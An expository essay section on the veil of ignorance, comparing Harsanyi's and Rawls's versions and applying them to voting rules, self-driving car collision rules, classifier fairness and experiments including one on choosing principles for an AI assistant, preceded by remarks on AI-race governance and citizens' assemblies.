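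The argument depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that could ruin everyone. Some officials seem to disagree. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes one at the US Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", and reports that President Trump threatened companies with criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow down. Under such threats, an American company might not dare to slow down even if it trusted its rivals completely.

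Several general objections to citizens' assemblies also apply here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and too little on the lasting publics that shape what people do together. A trade union or a party can punish a government that breaks its word, but an assembly can't, because its members disperse when it ends. Landemore responds in her August essay that a global constitution could gain weight as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it and violators would lose standing. She expects this to take decades, so it would do little to control an AI race that may be over in a few years.

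It is also unclear which questions an assembly could answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance so that officials can respond quickly to an emergency within them, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. On this view, an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable but would rely on evaluators to determine whether a model exceeds that level. The assembly would then be no more credible than the evaluators, so Landemore and Tang's plan still needs evaluators whom rival governments trust.

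Another post on the forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, warns of the danger of holding an assembly too early. If a world assembly in the early 1970s had called climate change a problem for the distant future, governments could have cited that conclusion for decades. The post predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up in most countries' assemblies unless the organisers raised it. Regular assemblies with the power to overturn earlier conclusions would reduce the danger, but if the next assembly could lift a limit on AI development, rivals would have less assurance that a slowdown would last.

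## Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance

Members of a citizens' assembly can hear evidence and argue for weeks, but they still know how old, healthy and rich they are. A 30-year-old who votes to give young patients priority for liver transplants may think the rule is right, or may just expect to gain from it. The veil of ignorance is meant to remove this self-interest.

The rule someone would choose behind the veil depends on what she doesn't know and how she deals with the uncertainty. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about both.

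### Two versions of the veil

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of taking each member's place. The economist William Vickrey had sketched a similar choice in 1945. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) explains that Vickrey's chooser doesn't know which income she will get but otherwise stays herself. From 1955 on, Harsanyi's chooser also takes on the tastes of the person she becomes. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of a student dormitory that serves a lot of fish. Whether that is fair depends on how much the students like fish, not on the tastes of the person judging the menu.

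Rawls called his version the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes people who know nothing about their own characteristics, their ideas of a good life, or their social and historical circumstances. They know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, and they choose principles of justice from a list of the major theories. Because they don't know what they will value, they try to secure what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Rawls also gave them no way to estimate how likely they are to end up in each position in society.

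| | Harsanyi | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| What she is choosing | Any social arrangement, large or small | Principles for a society's main institutions |
| Her chance of each position | Equal for everyone's position | Unknown |
| Her tastes and values | Those of whoever she becomes | Unknown |
| What she compares | Utility | Primary goods |
| Her choice | The highest average utility | Equal basic liberties, then the best prospects for the worst-off group |

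### How an equal chance leads to the highest average

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive Harsanyi's rule from two principles. The first is that one option is better than another if a rational and sympathetic person would prefer it given an equal chance of being anyone. "Rational" means that she follows expected utility theory. The second is that when a sympathetic person imagines being someone else, she ranks that person's prospects exactly as that person does.

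Take the invented outcomes M, H and P from the discussion of welfare functions. Under M, the utilities of Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are 4, 8, 14 and 22. The chooser has one chance in four of being each of them, so M is worth

¼ × 4 + ¼ × 8 + ¼ × 14 + ¼ × 22 = 12

With n people, the same calculation gives

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the average utility. It is 11.5 for H and 10.5 for P, so she chooses M. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also yields a sum of utilities, but it doesn't use an imaginary chooser.

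The derivation is short because its premises are strong. The second principle determines how the chooser ranks Ana's prospects against each other, but not how she compares being Ana with being Ben. She has to make that comparison herself before she can put everyone's utility on one scale. Mongin points out that two equally impartial people could make it differently. Each would maximise average utility, but they might disagree about which outcome has the highest average. Harsanyi's argument that the same psychological laws govern everyone is meant to rule out such disagreement, but it requires knowledge that nobody has.

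Mongin also argues that not knowing who you will be is different from having an equal chance of being anyone. Somebody who knows nothing about a bent coin has no particular reason to think that heads will come up half the time. Harsanyi has a good answer. The equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests start with the same weight, so they needn't be an estimate of anything. This makes the assumption much easier to accept, but it weakens the argument, because many people hoped to derive equal weights from the veil, and on this reading Harsanyi assumes them from the start.

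### Why Rawls chose maximin

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that people in the original position would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls called this last requirement the difference principle. A surgeon may earn more than a cleaner, for example, if the higher pay attracts people into surgery and leaves the poorest better off than equal pay would.

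The difference principle is a form of maximin, and maximin is usually a bad way to make decisions. Rawls knew this. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, quotes him conceding that it is "clearly" not a suitable guide in general. He thought it made sense only in a situation with three unusual features:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- She cares little about what she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
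- The alternatives could leave her in a position she could hardly accept.

Rawls believed the original position has all three. The choosers know too little about their society to estimate their chances of being rich or poor. His principles would guarantee everyone a satisfactory life, so a chooser would have little reason to risk losing it for a better one. And a society that pursued the highest average utility might seriously restrict some people's freedom if others gained enough.

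This last danger is also the main reason he put liberty first. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) lists the basic liberties as freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties and freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. A society may not trade them for economic gains, even gains that go to the poorest. Somebody behind the veil might turn out to belong to a minority religion whose duties she regards as absolute. Rawls thought she couldn't take those duties seriously and also risk her freedom to follow them for a chance of higher income. He limited this strict priority to societies prosperous enough for people to make real use of their liberties.

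Rawls also considered whether people could keep the agreement, since it binds them for life. Under the average-utility rule, those who do badly would have to accept worse prospects so that luckier people could have more, and he doubted that they could do so willingly. Under the difference principle, the worst-off group at least knows that no other arrangement would have left the worst-off with more.

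In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". He set out to defend the first without relying on the second.

### Harsanyi's attack

Harsanyi first objects to maximin as a general rule for choosing, because someone who followed it could never cross a street. In his example, you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Under maximin you compare only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if you stay and death if you go, so you should stay in New York however safe the plane is.

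Rawls had already given up maximin for decisions like this, so the example matters only if the original position resembles them. Harsanyi thinks it does. In his view, maximin leads to sensible choices only where expected utility theory would lead to much the same ones.

He also denies that anyone can choose without probabilities. Suppose someone is offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If she takes the first bet, she is acting as though the candidate's chance of winning is at least half, whether or not she has thought about it. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were almost certain, but nobody behind the veil has reason to be so sure that she will be the worst-off person in society.

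This argument proves less than it seems to. The economist Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities explains that preference, and whether it is irrational is still in dispute. But avoiding unknown odds is much less extreme than following maximin, so Ellsberg's finding isn't enough to justify Rawls's difference principle.

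Harsanyi then considers maximin as a standard of fairness. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to save only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle, the doctor should give the drug to the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two.

It isn't clear that Rawls's principle of favoring the worst-off would give the drug to the cancer patient. Suppose the healthy patient would live 40 more years with the drug and the cancer patient half a year, and whoever goes without it dies now. The worst-off patient then has zero years left in both cases. In a tie, the version of the principle that Rawls prefers compares the next-worst-off person, so the healthy patient gets the drug because 40 years is more than half a year. The answer changes only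 if we count the cancer itself as making the cancer patient's life worse overall.

His other example is harder to answer. A society can use its leftover resources either to teach advanced mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or to give a severely disabled person training that would bring only a trivial improvement. The disabled person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires spending the resources on the training, however small its benefit and however large the other person's loss.

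Rawls replied that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a country's choice between giving scarce medical staff to the patients who would benefit most and giving them to the most hopeless cases affects hundreds of thousands of people, and he asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply to it.

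Rawls has a better reply, because he limits the difference principle by the kind of institution and not the number of people. He meant it to regulate institutions like property law and taxation, which shape people's prospects from birth. He also set serious illness and disability aside when he worked out the principle. But these limits shield the principle from Harsanyi's examples without resolving them, so it doesn't help a hospital that needs a rule for allocating livers.

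Several smaller exchanges follow the same pattern:

- Rawls thought that sacrificing the worse off for a greater total treats them as mere means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a resource she had no prior right to isn't using her. If it were, giving absolute priority to a trivial need would use everyone whose greater need goes unmet.
- Rawls argued that a choice based on maximin would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thinks that any descendant who wasn't the worst-off person could complain, for instance if she lost a life-saving drug because of it.
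- Harsanyi asks who a philosopher is to tell poor countries that no amount of economic development can justify any curtailment of civil liberties. Rawls's limit on the priority of liberty already covers much of this, since he allowed restrictions that a society needs in order to reach the point where everyone can enjoy equal liberties.
- Applied between generations, the difference principle seems to forbid saving, since later generations will probably be richer anyway. Rawls avoided this by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants, which Harsanyi regards as an improvised exception.

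Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find Harsanyi's response to Rawls persuasive. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people misread the dispute when they treat it as a technical one about decision theory. On his account, Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi included them to model an impersonal point of view. This probably best explains why the argument has lasted so long. Harsanyi makes a strong case that a person choosing only for herself wouldn't use maximin, but he does less to answer the worry about what commitments separate people can reasonably ask of each other once they know who has lost.

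### Three rules and three outcomes

Applied to the invented outcomes, the two rules disagree, and a third rule that combines them disagrees with both:

| Outcome | Utilities of Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev | Average | Minimum | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4, 8, 14, 22 | 12 | 4 | Highest average |
| H | 6, 8, 13, 19 | 11.5 | 6 | Highest average with nobody below 6 |
| P | 8, 9, 11, 14 | 10.5 | 8 | Maximin |

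This simplifies Rawls, who compared groups by their primary goods and not individuals by their utility.

The guaranteed minimum is a serious alternative to maximin because most of Rawls's reasons support it too. If 6 is enough for a decent life, nobody under H ends up in an unacceptable position, and the worst-off person may well be able to accept the agreement. Many participants in laboratory experiments have preferred a rule of this kind. Anyone who chooses P over H then needs a further reason for taking a total of 7 points from Cara and Dev to give Ana and Ben 3.

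The drawback of a guaranteed minimum is that somebody has to set it. A minimum of 4 selects M, anything above 4 and up to 6 selects H, and anything above 6 and up to 8 selects P. Rawls suspected that people who argue about the right level are guided by the difference principle without admitting it. A strict minimum also shares maximin's main fault in a milder form, because a minimum of 6 rejects any outcome that leaves one person at 5.9, however well everyone else does.

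*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) reaches a different position between the two. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's framework but lets the chooser give more weight to the worse positions. With four people, the weights might be 7/16 for the worst-off, then 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 for the best-off. M then scores 8.25, H 8.75 and P 9.25, so P wins, although every position still has some weight. With weights closer to equal, M can win. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that she keeps Harsanyi's assumption that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and that her argument fails without it.

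### Choosing a voting rule before knowing the votes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a more realistic veil in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who write a constitution know who they are, but they can't tell which side of each future decision they will be on, because the rules will last a long time and cover many decisions. A committee that chooses its voting rule before it sees any patients is in a similar position.

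Buchanan and Tullock thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would weigh two problems when choosing how many votes a proposal needs. If a few votes are enough, each person runs a high risk that others will impose something harmful on her. If nearly everyone must agree, bargaining takes longer and the last few holdouts can demand favours. The best threshold, which need not be a majority, minimizes the combined burden of these problems, so it should be higher for decisions that can do serious harm.

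In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting threshold gives a person the best chance of getting her way, and Michael Taylor proved that majority rule does. Suppose each of five voters is equally likely to favour or oppose any change, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a voter gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her. That happens in 11 of the 16 ways they can vote, a chance of 0.6875. If change needs unanimity, she always gets her way when she opposes it, but when she favours it, all four others must agree, which has a chance of 1/16. Her overall chance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16 = 0.53125.

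The result assumes that an unwanted change is exactly as bad as a wanted one is good. The last column below shows how a voter fares on average if a wanted change gains her 1 and an unwanted one costs her 3:

| Votes needed for change | Chance of getting her way | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.6875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.53125 | 0.03125 |

Four votes is now the best threshold, which supports Buchanan and Tullock's point about harmful decisions. If an unwanted change causes a loss greater than 4, unanimity is best.

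The assumption that people vote independently matters even more. Suppose three of the five always vote together, the other two always vote the opposite way, and the three favour change half the time. Under majority rule, the three always get their way and the two never do, so people get their way 60% of the time on average. If change needs unanimity, nothing ever changes, and everyone gets their way half the time. The Rawls–Harsanyi dispute therefore returns wherever the same people keep losing. In this example, a chooser with an equal chance of being any of the five would pick majority rule for its higher average, while one who followed maximin would pick unanimity.

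### A collision rule for self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's idea into a program in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). When a crash is unavoidable, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under every manoeuvre it could make. It then compares the lowest chance under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre where that chance is highest. Unlike the Moral Machine's approach, this doesn't depend on what the public thinks of the people involved.

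Suppose that if the car stays on course, one person has a 0.10 chance of survival and another has 0.90. If it swerves, their chances are 0.12 and 0.15. Leben's rule makes the car swerve, because the lowest chance rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The first person gains 2 percentage points and the second loses 75. The expected number of survivors falls from 1 to 0.27.

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, objects that the rule gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off person. Rawls's own conditions for using maximin support the objection, because this case doesn't meet them. The probabilities are not unknown, since the car has estimates of them. A 0.12 chance of survival is not a satisfactory minimum, and anyone would care a great deal about having 0.90 instead. The worst outcome of staying on course is also not much worse than the worst outcome of swerving. Somebody with an equal chance of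 being either person would survive 50% of the time if the car stayed on course and 13.5% of the time if it swerved.

Using maximin separately in many algorithms causes another problem, which Ulrik Franke analysed in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024). For example, one program might allocate housing support and another training. The first can give Ana and Ben 3 units each, or 2 to Ana and 8 to Ben. The second can give them 3 each, or 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Maximin chooses the equal split both times, so each person ends up with 6 units, but each would have had 10 if both programs had chosen the unequal split. This is a practical reason to take seriously Rawls's restriction of the difference principle to basic institutions, since only someone looking at all the programs together can see who is worst off.

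### Classifiers and fairness measures

Hoda Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort people into groups such as those who get a loan and those who don't. They imagine someone who will be one of the applicants but doesn't know which. She cares about the average benefit to applicants, but also dislikes the risk of being one of the unlucky ones. The classifier must therefore be as accurate as possible while keeping a welfare score above a chosen level:

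average of b^α ≥ τ

Here b is the benefit a person gets from the classifier's decision, α is a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the required level. A smaller α means a stronger dislike of risk.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to an applicant, a wrongful refusal 0 and a wrongful approval 2, and that α is ½. A classifier that decides all ten applicants' cases correctly scores 1. One that wrongly refuses one person and wrongly approves another gives the same average benefit, but scores only (8 + √0 + √2) / 10 = 0.94. With τ set at 0.95, the designer would have to reject the second classifier.

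The constraint fits into standard training methods, and in Heidari and colleagues' tests it often limited inequality between individuals, with some loss of accuracy. They present it as Rawlsian, but its cautious chooser, who averages over known chances, is much closer to Harsanyi's. The veil also covers only the applicants, so the welfare score leaves out the lender's losses. In the example, wrongly approving two people and getting everyone else right therefore scores 1.08, which is better than making no mistakes.

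Most research on fair algorithms uses statistical measures instead, which compare how a program treats different groups. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether someone behind the veil could have chosen these measures. They considered four:

- Equalised odds requires that people with the same need have the same chance of treatment, whichever group they belong to.
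- Equality of false negatives requires this only for people who need treatment.
- Equality of false positives requires it only for people who don't.
- Statistical parity requires equal treatment rates in each group, regardless of need.

In the main example, a program decides which patients to treat and knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of the first group and 20% of the second need treatment. A patient benefits if the program makes the right decision about her.

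| Policy | Right decisions in the first group | Right decisions in the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only the first group | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Treat a random half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Behind the veil, treating only the first group is clearly best. This policy has the highest average and is also best for whichever group does worse, so Harsanyi and Rawls would agree on it. But it violates all four measures, which the program can satisfy only by treating both groups at the same rate. Loosening the measures slightly wouldn't help, since this policy treats everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

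Liang and Lu prove that this conflict can arise for any of the four measures and any chooser behind the veil, however much she dislikes risk. In each case, there is some population in which the two approaches lead to different algorithms, provided that different patients are better off with different decisions. The approaches can still lead to the same algorithm in many populations. For example, if 80% of both groups needed treatment, the chooser would treat everyone, which satisfies all four measures.

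They can also agree when the stakes are unequal. If missing a needed treatment is five times as bad as having an unneeded one, treating the second group prevents a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 per patient and causes one of 0.8, so the chooser treats both groups. But if only 10% of the second group need treatment, treating them prevents a loss of 0.5 and causes one of 0.9, and the conflict returns.

Liang and Lu conclude that the statistical measures need a different justification, not that they are mistaken. One possible justification is that people care about more than whether a decision turns out well for them. A patient in the second group who needs treatment goes without it solely because of her group, and she may reasonably see this as a wrong even if she would have accepted the policy before she knew who she was. The chooser in Liang and Lu's model can't take this wrong into account, because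 her utility depends only on whether a patient needs treatment and whether the patient gets it. A designer could add the harm of unequal treatment to the utilities, but would then have to decide how large it is, because the veil of ignorance doesn't determine its size.

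## What people choose behind the veil in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi worked out what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance by reasoning alone. Since the 1980s, researchers have put volunteers behind simple versions of the veil to see what they choose.

### How researchers simulate a veil

Experimenters usually have people choose before they know how the choice will affect them. A participant picks a rule for dividing money, draws a position at random, such as the lowest of five income classes, and receives what the rule gives that position. Some experiments add a comparison group that learns its positions before choosing, to measure how much this knowledge changes people's choices.

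In a cheaper method, researchers describe a dilemma, ask the participant to imagine that she has an equal chance of being anyone in it, and ask what she would want for herself. They never assign her a position, and her choice doesn't affect what happens to her.

Neither method hides as much from participants as Rawls wanted. They still know their age, religion and politics, and they usually know that every position is equally likely, which is Harsanyi's assumption. So when people in a laboratory reject maximin, a defender of Rawls can reply that the experiment tested Harsanyi's veil.

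### Groups that chose a guaranteed floor

Rawls expected people behind the veil to agree unanimously on maximin, a prediction that Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, set out to test. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, extended the work to 98 experiments with students at the universities of Manitoba, Maryland, Florida State and Warsaw. Small groups discussed four principles for distributing income:

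- the highest possible income for the lowest class, which is maximin
- the highest average income
- the highest average income with nobody below a floor that the group sets
- the highest average income with the gap between top and bottom kept within a limit that the group sets

In the basic version, participants first practised alone. They chose a principle, drew a slip that assigned them an income class, and were paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. One slip for the lowest class listed incomes of $13,000 under maximin, $12,000 under the highest average with a $12,000 floor, and $6,000 under the highest average alone. A student who had chosen the highest average alone could therefore see that she had earned 60 cents and would have earned $1.30 under maximin.

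The group then talked for about 25 minutes on average. Members could propose principles of their own, and adopting one required a unanimous vote by secret ballot. They didn't know which income distributions were available. The researchers then drew a distribution that fitted the group's principle, or one at random from the full set if the group hadn't agreed.

Groups generally agreed, but rarely on maximin. Nearly four in five of those that made a choice picked the highest average with a guaranteed floor. This might appeal to people because, on the slip, a $12,000 floor gives the lowest class only $1,000 less than maximin would and leaves room for everyone else to earn more.

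Frohlich and Oppenheimer worried that a few dollars were a poor substitute for the lifetime prospects Rawls had in mind. In some sessions they made the lowest incomes lower and the highest ones higher. In others they gave each person a $40 credit and had the group decide how to distribute reductions from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. They also ran a version that never mentioned justice, in case students were picking whatever sounded fair to please the researchers. In another, students had to earn their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in dense prose by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, a task they knew nothing about when they chose.

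The requirement to agree may have favoured the floor, which is an obvious compromise between people who want maximin and people who want the highest average. The result therefore shows what groups can settle on, which may differ from what most members would have picked alone.

### Raising the cost of bad luck

Most people who choose alone don't choose maximin either. In one design, a participant decides how to split money between two players before she learns which of them she will be. She can give 240 units to one player and nothing to the other. Each step towards equality takes 20 units from the first player and gives 10 to the second, until both have 80. The equal split is the maximin choice, but it lowers the average from 120 to 80. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang found that 14% of 70 students in Taiwan chose the equal split, about the same share as in an earlier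 experiment with these options.

Teng and colleagues suspected that cash does not capture Rawls's idea, because he was concerned with primary goods. So they added a second task, in which students earned 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to its exact midpoint. Students who could see a number showing the slider's position completed 12.7 sliders on average, and those who could not completed 5.6. In one version, a player saw the number only if she had received at least 75 units in the split. Only the equal split gave both players that much, and 54% of 61 students chose it.

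This change is striking, but it isn't clear evidence for maximin, because Harsanyi's chooser would also have picked the equal split. With the 240–0 split, a typical student could expect 120 units from the split and about 275 from the sliders, or 395 in total. With the equal split, she could expect 80 and 381, or 461 in total. The experiment does support Rawls's idea that maximin becomes sensible when falling below some minimum does great harm.

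A later version gives a cleaner test. The split now determined only how precisely each player had to place the sliders, and the typical student would complete slightly fewer sliders on average under the equal split than under the most unequal one. Still, 35% of the 40 students chose the equal split, a sizeable minority for maximin when it lowers the average only slightly.

A veil may not be the best way to get people to accept maximin. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Herne and Suojanen in which 60% of participants followed maximin when they knew their positions and faced a large penalty for failing to agree unanimously, but few did so behind the veil. Presumably, someone who knows she will be at the bottom can hold out for better terms, while nobody behind the veil has a reason to do so yet.

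### Dilemmas about saving more people

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the imagination method in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Participants first said what they would want for themselves if they could turn out to be anyone affected. Then they answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma, and the researchers compared these later answers with those of people who hadn't done the exercise. There were four kinds of dilemma:

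- A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Behind the veil, a participant has a 5 in 6 chance of living if the push happens and a 1 in 6 chance if it doesn't.
- Nine earthquake victims can live if a hospital takes one current patient off oxygen, in the version that Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, describes.
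- A $200 donation can cure one American of blindness or two Indians. As Brancaccio and Shin (2020), in *Want to be fair?*, explain, participants behind the veil had a one in three chance of being the American. The researchers made a real donation according to one randomly selected participant's choice.
- A self-driving car can hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

In each kind of dilemma, the exercise made people more likely to favour the larger number of people. To check whether doing the arithmetic could explain this, the researchers had a comparison group in one of the car experiments work through odds too, but with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. This group was less in favour of sacrificing the passenger than people who had an equal chance of being any of the ten. Calculation alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect, though the reversed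 odds may have pushed the comparison group towards the passenger's side and so exaggerated the difference.

The team repeated the exercise early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. In the scenario, one ventilator is left, a 65-year-old arrives first, and a 25-year-old arrives moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Behind the veil, the participant has an equal chance of being either patient, so she gains an average of 27.5 years if the younger patient gets the ventilator and 7.5 if the older one does. Participants then judged whether giving it to the younger patient was morally acceptable.

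| Participants | Said yes without the exercise | Said yes after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| First study (414 people) | 53% | 66% |
| Replication (1,256 people) | 53% | 61% |
| People aged 60 or over in the replication (110 people) | 33% | 62% |

These figures leave out people who failed a comprehension question, which happened more often in the veil group, but the overall shift remained when the researchers included them. Without the exercise, older participants were much less willing than younger ones to favour the young, but among people who had done it, age made no detectable difference. That is what an exercise meant to remove self-interest should achieve.

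However, some people didn't find the choice they preferred behind the veil morally acceptable. In the replication, 77% of people behind the veil wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 61% of the same group then called that choice acceptable. Some participants evidently distinguished what they would want under equal odds from what a doctor may do.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

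Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, brought the veil to AI. The team, mostly from DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose one of two instructions for it:

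- collect trees for whichever players are "most disadvantaged" when the round begins
- collect as many trees as possible

Under the second instruction, the assistant worked in the dense fields, so the people who already had the most gained the most. In one of the two conditions, people chose behind the veil and learned their field only afterward, while the others already knew theirs.

The researchers report the effect as an odds ratio: the odds that people behind the veil choose to help the worst-off, divided by the same odds for people who know their field. If half the people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, their odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 would then mean odds of 2.6 to 1 behind the veil, or 72% of people, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%.

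| Study | People recruited | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description with bar charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same as study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game in which people steer a figure around a field | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | People know that the other players are bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

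The 9.3 is the least informative of these figures because the sample was small and the interval is very wide. Studies 2 and 3 were much larger, and the team had published its plans for both in advance. They suggest that the veil multiplies the odds by about two or three.

In Study 5, people saw the same bar charts but no description of what the assistant would do, and the veil no longer made a significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need principles stated in words to reason about them morally. They may be right, but with 196 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a smaller effect.

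### Whether people stick to their choice

After the harvest, each participant got a new random field and said which instruction she would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some had chosen an instruction that helped them in the first round but would not help them in the new one. Among these participants in study 2, those who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a dense field, and 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had not been behind the veil. Those who had chosen the largest harvest now had a sparse field, and most abandoned their choice whether they had been behind the veil (29% kept it) or not (33%).

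Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's view that people continue to endorse what they chose behind the veil. But the gap between 66% and 30% could also have a more mundane explanation. People in the comparison group knew they were in a sparse field when they told the assistant to help sparse fields. Many were probably just helping themselves, so they switched when their position changed. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The veil may therefore have filtered out selfish supporters of the principle without making anyone more committed to it. Participants also lost nothing by sticking to the principle, since the extra round never took place. In studies 4 and 5, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

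### Fairness or caution

Someone might help the worst-off because she thinks it is fair, or because she is afraid of getting the worst field. To separate these motives, the researchers asked people to explain their choice in their own words and measured their attitudes to risk with a questionnaire. Raters who didn't know which group a person was in marked every mention of fairness or equality in the explanations.

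Among people behind the veil in study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices, on a standard measure of model fit. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and two measures of political views for 2.5% and 1.0%. The veil also made people more likely to mention fairness in every study except the one with known bots, where the difference was just short of statistical significance.

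The 51.2% and 6.5% figures rest on very different kinds of evidence, so the contrast between them is less decisive than it looks. People explained their choice after making it and seeing the result, and anyone who has just told a machine to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. The risk questionnaire measured general attitudes, so it did not benefit from this kind of after-the-fact justification. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field was coming, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could express either concern for fairness or aversion to risk.

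The study with known bots further complicates the fairness explanation. Helping a bot in a sparse field benefits nobody, yet the veil still made people more likely to choose the instruction to do so. Perhaps they were protecting themselves, or applying a habit of fairness where it had no purpose. Earlier evidence is also mixed. Weidinger and colleagues cite Schildberg-Hörisch, who found that people gave more priority to the worse position when another person's payoff was at stake as well as their own, but Teng and colleagues found no significant difference when they made the same comparison in Taiwan.

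### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The options people were given explain most of the apparent difference between Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the veil seems to make people favour the greatest number, and Weidinger and colleagues', where it seems to make them favour the worst-off. In Huang and colleagues' footbridge dilemma, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst-off person fares equally badly either way and maximin gives a tie. The version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person favours saving the five. In their ventilator case, the shorter life ends at 25 if the older patient gets the machine and at 65 if the younger one does, so maximin also favours the younger patient.

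In those dilemmas, therefore, helping the greatest number conflicts with other moral ideas, not with helping the worst-off. Those ideas include first come, first served, and a ban on killing one person to save others. Helping the worst-off lowers the total only in the harvest and money-split experiments, so only those are relevant to the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi.

Even these experiments differ in the options they offer. In the earlier invented example, Ana, the worst-off person, gets 4 under M, 6 under H and 8 under P. Someone who wants the highest average with nobody below 6 would pick H. If a researcher offers only M and P, she has to pick P, and the researcher counts her as a supporter of maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could choose something like H, and most did. Weidinger and colleagues' participants had no such option, so some of those who chose to help the worst-off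 probably wanted a floor rather than maximin. The researchers themselves suggest testing such mixed principles for AI.

The stakes also matter, as the sliders showed. Wording matters too, since "most disadvantaged" invites more sympathy than a column of numbers. Both groups in Weidinger and colleagues' study read the same words, so the phrase can't explain the veil's effect by itself, but it may have helped people behind the veil see the choice as a question of fairness.

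### How far the results carry

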